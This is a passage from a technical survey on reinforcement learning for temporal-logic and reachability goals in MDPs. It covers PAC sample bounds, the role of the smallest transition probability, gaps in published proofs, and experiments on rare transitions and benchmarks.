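Algorithms that know the graph usually collect samples, compute confidence intervals for the transition probabilities, and derive an interval for the best success probability, repeating these steps until that last interval is narrow enough. Kueffner and colleagues found that most published proofs for such algorithms have a gap, because they allow the full error probability δ each time the learner computes its intervals. If each interval has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of many is wrong can be far higher, and the learner stops at the first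 one that is narrow enough, even if it is wrong. Ashok and colleagues avoid this by allowing δ/2 for the first round, δ/4 for the second and so on. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that are all correct at once with probability 1 − δ, however often the learner checks them.

The graph alone is enough to answer some questions, such as whether any policy succeeds with probability 1. In the delivery robot's graph, driving slowly leads either to the goal or back to the dock, so a robot that keeps driving slowly reaches the goal with probability 1, whether an attempt succeeds one time in five or one time in a million. In the variant pair, both actions can lead to q, so no policy is certain to succeed.

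*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* explains that the same is true of every LTL formula. One can compute the best satisfaction probability in two steps. First, one finds all states of the combined system from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, which requires only the graph. Then one finds the highest probability of reaching one of these states, which also requires the transition probabilities. The second step is what makes the variant pair hard.

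### What Fu and Topcu's algorithm needs

*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) gives another PAC algorithm for LTL, but later papers disagree about what it assumes. Perez et al. and Asadi et al. say the learner must know the graph. Ashok et al. and Kueffner et al. say it must know a mixing time, and Yang et al. say it must know the time until the MDP reaches a steady state.

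The algorithm itself takes a time T as input, not the graph. T is an upper bound on what Fu and Topcu call the state-value mixing time. An optimal policy satisfies the formula by reaching an accepting end component and staying there. The policy's mixing time is the number of steps after which, from every starting state, its probability of having reached such a component is within ε of its probability of ever reaching one. For the hard pair with ε = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the mixing time is 2,302 steps.

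Knowing T is enough for "eventually reach the goal", because the learner can use T as a deadline and recognizes success as soon as it reaches the goal. It is not enough for safety formulas. Suppose a robot must stay dry forever and has to choose once between two shelters, one sound and one that floods with probability η at each step. The best policy goes to the sound shelter, which takes one step, so T is 1 whichever shelter is sound and however small η is. Fu and Topcu's bound is polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the sizes of the MDP and the automaton, so it is the same for every η. But the learner cannot tell which shelter is sound until it sees a flood, so, as in the proof for safety formulas, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − η) samples.

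Fu and Topcu's proof contains the mistaken claim that the learner has identified the graph once it has sampled every action often enough. Those samples can easily miss a rare flood, in which case the learner mistakes the leaky shelter for an accepting end component. Their definition requires an approximate model to have the same graph as the true environment, but their algorithm doesn't ensure that the learned model does. Alur and colleagues had found a similar mistake in an earlier LTL proof.

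The proof works if the learner knows both the graph and T. The guarantee requires both, so each of the later descriptions, which mention only one, is incomplete. Perez and colleagues don't need the graph because their recurrence time covers bad policies as well as good ones. A policy that chooses the leaky shelter settles only after the flood, so a small η makes the recurrence time long.

### Guessing the smallest probability

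If the extra input T is unknown, the learner can guess it. Fu and Topcu suggest starting with T = 1 and increasing it by 1 each time. On the hard pair, with T = 1, even the best policy succeeds with probability p. If p is below ε, every policy looks good enough, and the learner cannot tell from the data that T is too small.

The staged algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* guesses p_min instead, using 1/2^k in stage k for the guess, the allowed loss and the allowed failure probability. Each stage works as follows:

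1. The learner simulates runs. It mostly follows the policy from the previous stage, but with some fixed probability μ it takes a random action, so that it eventually tries everything.
2. It looks for sets of states in which it could stay forever. To decide that an action never leaves such a set, it uses Ashok and colleagues' test with 1/2^k in place of p_min.
3. It merges each of these sets into a single state and computes lower and upper bounds on the success probabilities.
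4. It returns a policy that is optimal in this model.

If the guess in stage k is right, any transition that the learner can reach appears in a single run with probability at least (μ/(2^k |A|))^|S|. The learner can use this bound to choose the number of runs, since it depends only on the guess and on quantities the learner knows. The bound is very conservative. On the simple hard pair with μ = 0.1, the learner would need about 8.6 trillion runs in stage 10 for the bound to give an expected count of one for the rarest transition, whereas if p is 0.001, a few thousand steps would be enough to see an exit.

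The convergence proof relies on 1/2^k eventually passing two thresholds. When it is at most p_min, the PAC guarantee applies. Once it is also below the difference in success probability between the best memoryless deterministic policy and the next best, a policy within the allowed loss must be exactly optimal, as in Le and colleagues' proof. On the hard pair, the difference is 1, so only the first threshold matters. On the variant pair with p = 0.001, the difference is 0.8 and p_min is 0.0001, because an exit to the less likely side has probability 0.1p. Both conditions therefore hold from stage 14.

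Beyond both thresholds, stage k returns a suboptimal policy with probability at most 1/2^k. For the hard pair with p = 0.001, the expected number of failures from stage 10 onwards is at most 1/2^10 + 1/2^11 + …, or about 0.002. If the probability of infinitely many failures were positive, the expected number would be infinite, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. This argument is the Borel–Cantelli lemma, which requires the allowed failure probabilities to have a finite sum but doesn't require the stages to be independent. If every stage failed independently with probability 0.1, infinitely many stages would fail with probability 1.

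Someone who knew the transition probabilities could calculate a stage by which both conditions hold. If these probabilities are all fractions with denominators of at most D, the success probabilities of two policies are either equal or differ somewhere by at least (2D)^(−2|A||S|) × 2^(−2|S|). For the hard pair with p = 1/1,000, this bound guarantees a difference of only about 4 × 10⁻⁴², which would put the threshold at stage 138 instead of stage 10.

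The learner can't tell whether its guess is small enough. Suppose one action reaches the goal half the time, and another leads to what looks like a dead end. If the apparent dead end has an exit to the goal, however unlikely, the second action is better because the robot will eventually get out. In stage 10, with an allowed error of 1/2^10, the learner rules out an exit after 7,095 samples without one. If the exit has probability one in a million, there is a 0.993 probability that it doesn't appear in the first 7,095 samples. Those samples then look the same as samples from an environment with no exit, so the learner can't detect its mistake from them. Later samples may correct the mistake, but at every stage an exit can be rare enough for the learner to miss.

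### Intervals and regret

Yang and colleagues list a best-effort guarantee as another way around their theorem. The learner works within a fixed budget and reports how good its result is, instead of reaching an accuracy chosen beforehand. Ashok and colleagues' algorithm can be used this way because it can be stopped at any time to give an interval that contains the best success probability with probability at least 1 − δ. However, that interval may be as wide as 1. On the hard pair, when p is one in a million, the learner sees no exit in 1,000 samples with probability 0.999, in which case it can report only that the best probability lies between 0 and 1.

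This guarantee still depends on p_min, because a learner that rules out an exit too early will lower the upper bound too far. For "eventually reach the goal", the lower bound doesn't need p_min, because it uses only observed transitions. If the lower bound for the delivery robot's policy reaches 0.9, the policy is within 0.1 of the best, since no probability exceeds 1. A learner that knows nothing about the environment may therefore sometimes confirm its success, but it cannot rely on this. On the variant pair, no policy succeeds with probability above 0.9, so a lower bound alone could never show that a policy is within 0.05 of the best.

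Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give a regret guarantee for LTL. Regret is the total success probability that a learner loses, over all its attempts, by not using the best policy from the start. A regret-free learner's average loss per attempt approaches zero. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* objects that such a learner may still use suboptimal policies infinitely often. For example, it could choose a bad policy only on attempts 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The bad choices would never end, but there would be only 1,000 of them in the first million attempts, and the average loss would still approach zero.

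The objection is correct if the aim is to end up with one good policy. But regret also measures performance during learning, for which the staged algorithm has no guarantee. It takes random actions in every stage, so a robot learning this way in the real world could keep crashing long after the algorithm had found the best policy. If the robot learns in a simulator, the crashes don't matter, and convergence to an optimal policy is the more useful guarantee.

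### Q-learning without a discount factor

In October 2026, Chang and Bansal, in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, proved convergence for a much simpler algorithm. Q-learning is a standard method that keeps one number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, without estimating any transition probabilities. Here the number estimates the best probability of reaching the goal after taking a in s. When the agent moves from s to s′, the algorithm changes its estimate to

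Q(s, a) + α × (max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ in s′, and the step size α shrinks as the agent repeats the action. The value is fixed at 1 in the goal and at 0 in the other final states.

Ordinary Q-learning converges because a discount factor shrinks the errors in the estimates with each update. Chang and Bansal use no discount factor, but they assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state. Let T_max be the longest expected time to reach one, over all policies and starting states. If one divides each state's error by the longest expected time from that state, an exact update of all the estimates multiplies the largest of these scaled errors by at most 1 − 1/T_max. On the hard pair, T_max is 1/p, so for p = 0.001 the factor is 0.999. The algorithm does not need this factor as an input, and its greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest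 estimate, is optimal from some point on.

The result gives no sample count for reaching a given accuracy, and the theorem rules out any count that doesn't depend on p. The assumption that every policy eventually finishes is also knowledge about the environment. If the delivery robot could wait at the dock, it might never finish. Waiting one step doesn't reduce its chance of reaching the goal later, so the correct estimate for waiting would be 1, the same as for driving slowly. A greedy robot could then break the tie in favour of waiting at every step and never leave.

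Chang and Bansal point out that merging the states in which an agent can stay forever converts any MDP into one that meets their assumption. But this requires knowing the graph. A learner without it has to decide from samples whether it can stay in a state forever or there is a rare exit, which is the original difficulty. Chang and Bansal did this merging beforehand for three of their nine test problems.

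### Whether anyone can know p_min

A natural objection to all the PAC algorithms that use p_min is that someone who doesn't know the transition probabilities will rarely know the smallest one. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* makes this point about both p_min and the measures of time.

Ashok and colleagues reply that p_min is a fairly light assumption in many realistic cases. For chemical reactions, scientists typically know limits on the reaction rates. For a model written in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems, one can obtain a limit from the model's text without working out all its states. These are good examples, but the second applies to a system that somebody has already described, so it offers little help to a robot in an environment where nobody has written down the probabilities.

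The learner needs only a lower bound on p_min, not its exact value. A bound that is too low requires more samples but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. The number of samples needed to rule out an exit is roughly proportional to 1/p_min, so using 0.000001 instead of 0.001 multiplies it by about a thousand. A bound that is too high can invalidate the guarantee. For example, if the bound is set to 0.01 but the true exit probability is 0.001, then at δ_T = 0.1 the learner rules out an exit after 230 samples without one, and it will miss the real exit with probability 0.79.

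One could also treat p_min as a modelling decision and ignore all events rarer than, say, one in a billion per step. This hardly matters for a task with a deadline of a thousand steps, but it completely changes the answer for "always stay dry", because a shelter that floods with probability one in a billion per step will eventually flood. A designer willing to ignore that flood probably cares about a long but finite period, and could state that period in the formula instead.

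The measures of time may be easier to estimate when people have experience with similar tasks. An engineer who knows that deliveries usually take a few hundred steps could set a generous upper bound on the expected conditional distance without knowing any transition probabilities. But that experience has to come from policies close to the best one, and the best policy in a new environment may be much slower than any the engineer has seen. Asadi and colleagues leave methods for estimating the distance in particular models to future work. Their general upper bound, (1/p_min)^|S|, again requires knowing p_min. For the simple hard pair with p = 0.001, it gives a billion steps, while the actual distance is a thousand.

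## What experiments show about rare transitions

The lower bound for the hard pair applies to every learner, but practical algorithms may need far more samples than this minimum. The proofs also don't show how often rare transitions matter in environments not designed to be difficult. Three groups of researchers have run experiments relevant to these questions.

### Fifteen algorithms on the hard pair

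Yang and colleagues asked whether the number of samples that existing LTL algorithms need depends on the transition probabilities. They combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three learning algorithms, which gave 15 combinations. One of the reward schemes, by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, dates from 2014. The others, from 2019 and 2020, are the scheme with two discount factors by Bozkurt and colleagues and three schemes by Hahn and colleagues. The learning algorithms were:

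- Q-learning.
- Double Q-learning, which keeps two sets of estimates so as not to overrate actions.
- SARSA, which updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, not the best one.

The first task was F h in the simple form of the hard pair. The exit probability p took five values from 0.1 to 0.001, and the number of training steps N took 21 values from 10 to 100,000. For each of the 105 combinations of p and N, Yang and colleagues trained the algorithm repeatedly and counted how often its policy came within ε = 0.1 of the best. They stopped when the standard error of this success rate was at most 0.01, which takes about 900 runs if the true rate is 0.9.

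For every p, the success rate of Q-learning with Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, and it took more steps to rise when p was smaller. The other 14 combinations of algorithm and scheme gave similar results.

Yang and colleagues plot the number of steps needed for a 90% success rate but do not list the values. The table gives two theoretical minimums for comparison.

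| Exit probability p | Lower bound for the pair (δ = 0.1) | Steps for a 90% chance of seeing an exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 22 |
| 0.0316 | 51 | 72 |
| 0.01 | 161 | 230 |
| 0.00316 | 509 | 727 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 2,302 |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison because the lower bound for the pair allows for a lucky guess when the learner sees no exit, and an algorithm whose success rate starts at 0 evidently doesn't benefit from guessing. The experiment apparently used only one of the two MDPs, so an algorithm that happened to favor the right action could have succeeded without any samples. Yang and colleagues chose learning settings with which every algorithm converged within 100,000 steps. For p = 0.001, the true counts should therefore lie between 2,302 and about 100,000, which is at most about 60 times the lower bound for the pair.

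Part of this gap comes from how Q-learning updates its estimates. The lower bound is calculated as if the learner needed to see only one exit. With p = 0.1, the agent has a 0.65 probability of seeing an exit within ten steps, yet the success rate at ten steps was about 0. In Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme, the agent receives rewards only in h. If all its estimates start at zero, the first visit raises only the estimate for h. The agent has to move from g to h a second time before its estimate for the right action goes up. If it tries both actions equally often and p = 0.001, it needs about 7,800 steps for a 90% chance of making two such moves.

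Even then, the agent can easily rank the actions wrongly. Taking the wrong action once and the right one from then on lowers the success probability by only about p, because an exit at that step is unlikely. With p = 0.001, Q-learning has to detect a difference of about 0.001 between its two estimates.

### How fast the sample count grows

Yang and colleagues write that the required number of samples "grows exponentially" as p decreases, and Yang repeats this in his thesis. The description is misleading because the lower bound is roughly proportional to 1/p for small p.

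The wording probably comes from the choice of values for p. Each value is the previous one divided by √10, or about 3.16, and the lower bound grows by about the same factor each time. This looks exponential when plotted against the step number or the number of decimal places in p. Exponential growth in 1/p would be much faster. If the bound doubled whenever 1/p rose by 10, it would double 99 times between p = 0.1 and p = 0.001, growing by a factor of about 6 × 10^29.

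When the number of samples needed grows as 1/p, an exit with probability one in a million requires a few million samples, which a fast simulator can supply. F h is unlearnable because 1/p can't be bounded in advance, and it would be unlearnable even if the number of samples grew much more slowly.

In every test, 100,000 steps were enough, so the experiment alone could not have shown that some cases need more, as the proof does.

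### The sticky gridworld

The second task was "eventually reach the goal" in a grid adapted from Sadigh and colleagues. The agent starts in the lower left corner and chooses a direction at each step. It moves that way with probability 1 − p and stays where it is with probability p. Red cells trap it forever. Yang and colleagues varied p from 0.9 down to 0.6 and N from 3,540 to 90,000, or to 150,000 if an algorithm had not converged by then. (Their printed formula, 0.9 × 0.903^(−i), gives probabilities above 1 from i = 2 onwards. The intended values are presumably 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.60.)

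Here a large p makes the task hard by slowing the agent down. A successful move takes 10 attempts on average when p is 0.9 and 2.5 when p is 0.6. In the hard pair, the average wait ranges from 10 to 1,000 steps. Every transition in the grid has a probability of at least 0.1, so 22 attempts are enough to see any particular one with probability 0.9. If some path avoids the traps, the best policy reaches the goal with probability 1 for each of these values of p.

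The training schedule may itself have made reaching the goal a rare event. Yang and colleagues list a reset every ten steps for all three learning algorithms, apparently in both tasks. If the goal is four cells away, even an agent that always chooses the correct direction reaches it before the reset with probability 0.013 when p is 0.9 and 0.62 when p is 0.6. Resetting less often would remove most of this difference without changing the environment. The gridworld results therefore confirm that slow environments take longer to learn, but they are weak evidence about rare transitions.

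### How loose the known bounds are

Perez and colleagues tested their PAC algorithm, which takes the ε-recurrence time T as an input, on two small problems. In the first, an agent in a gridworld has to visit two cells infinitely often without falling into a trap. If it aims north-east, for example, it moves north or east with probability 0.4 each and stays put with probability 0.2. Combined with the automaton, the problem has 12 states and 4 actions, and T is 19.

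With ε = 1/20 and δ = 1/10, Perez and colleagues' formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, or up to 3.4 billion in total. The program took about 40 minutes. The theorem guarantees only a policy within 6ε = 0.3 of the best. Perez and colleagues never saw a run end with a suboptimal policy, and they suggest that the formula may require more samples than necessary.

That is almost certainly right for this gridworld. The proof adds up the largest possible errors over all 12 states and 19 steps, so it requires every estimated probability to be accurate to within 0.05/(12 × 19), or about 0.0002. But no outcome in this environment has a probability below 0.2, so 28 samples of an action include any particular outcome with probability at least 0.998.

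The second problem is a chain of states. In each state the agent can continue or try to jump to success, and the chance that a jump works halves from one state to the next. The formula requires about 43 million samples per action and state. Perez and colleagues also ran the algorithm 20 times at each of several smaller sample sizes, and found that a small number of samples was typically enough. Twenty runs are too few to check the failure probability, because an algorithm that failed 10% of the time would still have a 0.12 probability of no failures in 20 runs.

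These results concern the upper bounds, which may well be improved. They do not weaken the lower bound for the hard pair, and a simple learner matches that bound exactly.

### Optimal policies on standard benchmarks

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* reports the experiments most favourable to learning in practice. They test the staged algorithm that guesses the smallest transition probability, on nine problems from a public collection for verification tools. Most are models of protocols, such as devices sharing a communication channel. Each problem had ten trials, with a limit of 36 hours on one processor core.

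| Benchmark | States | Best success probability | Stage at which the policy settled | Samples until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |
| Philosophers 3 | 956 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Consensus 2 | 272 | 1.00 | 2 | 397,467 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
| IJ 10 | 1,023 | 1.00 | 2 | 822,547 |
| Firewire | 623 | 1.00 | 2 | 3,377,329 |
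| Pacman | 498 | 0.55 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 0.50 | 2 | 569,282,328 |

The policies settled at stage 2 in the median case, and their measured success probabilities were within 0.01 of the best. At that stage, the algorithm still assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/4. On Rabin 3, it found an optimal policy after visiting only 3.9% of the states and 2% of the transitions. However, settling at an early stage can still take many samples, as it did on CSMA.

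On the dining philosophers problem, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the lower and upper bounds on the best success probability began to converge only around stage 16. The experimenters could recognise the policy as optimal at stage 2 because they knew the right answer, but a user with an unknown environment would have had no way to tell that it was optimal.

Some of the benchmarks did little to test the choice of policy. On Zeroconf, the best success probability is 0 to two decimal places, so hardly any policy could do noticeably worse. On six others it is 1, but the results table does not include a random policy, so it is unclear how many policies would have done equally well. CSMA and Pacman are more informative because their best probabilities are close to 1/2.

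The tested program also differs from the algorithm in the proof. The proof requires an "astronomically large" number of simulations, so the program instead runs a number that grows only with the square of the stage number and in proportion to the number of states found. It ends a simulation that has found no new states for a long time, and it stops altogether when its bounds no longer improve by more than a set amount. These shortcuts are sensible, but they would fail if an exit were rare enough, and the convergence theorem doesn't cover a program that stops.

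### Does the worst case matter?

Alur and colleagues, who proved the impossibility result for safety formulas, acknowledge that many methods for learning from logical formulas work well empirically. This is consistent with their proof because a PAC guarantee has to hold in every environment, and an experiment covers only a few. The proof's practical relevance depends on whether the environments people care about resemble the hard pair.

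One reason for optimism is that realistic environments may have structure that the theorem does not account for. It describes an environment only by its numbers of states and actions, which Perez and colleagues argue may not fully capture the complexity of its dynamics. If every important event is fairly common, or if the rare ones hardly affect which policy is best, a learner can do well with a moderate number of samples. The benchmark results fit this explanation.

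But those benchmarks are models written in advance. In a robot's real surroundings, the events that matter most for "never crash" are often rare, such as a sensor fault. Good average results on benchmarks give little assurance about an environment that contains such an event.

Yang accepts that formal guarantees may be unnecessary in some applications, such as those where performing better than the average human is enough, but considers them essential in driving, healthcare and finance. The distinction is reasonable, but allowing a larger loss does not reduce the number of samples needed for a guarantee on the hard pair, where the lower bound is the same for every allowed loss below 1/2. In low-stakes applications, people can rely on tests instead of a guarantee.

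Tests have the same limitation as the learner because they also use finitely many samples. To be 95% confident that a shelter floods less often than once in a million steps, a tester has to observe about three million steps without a flood.
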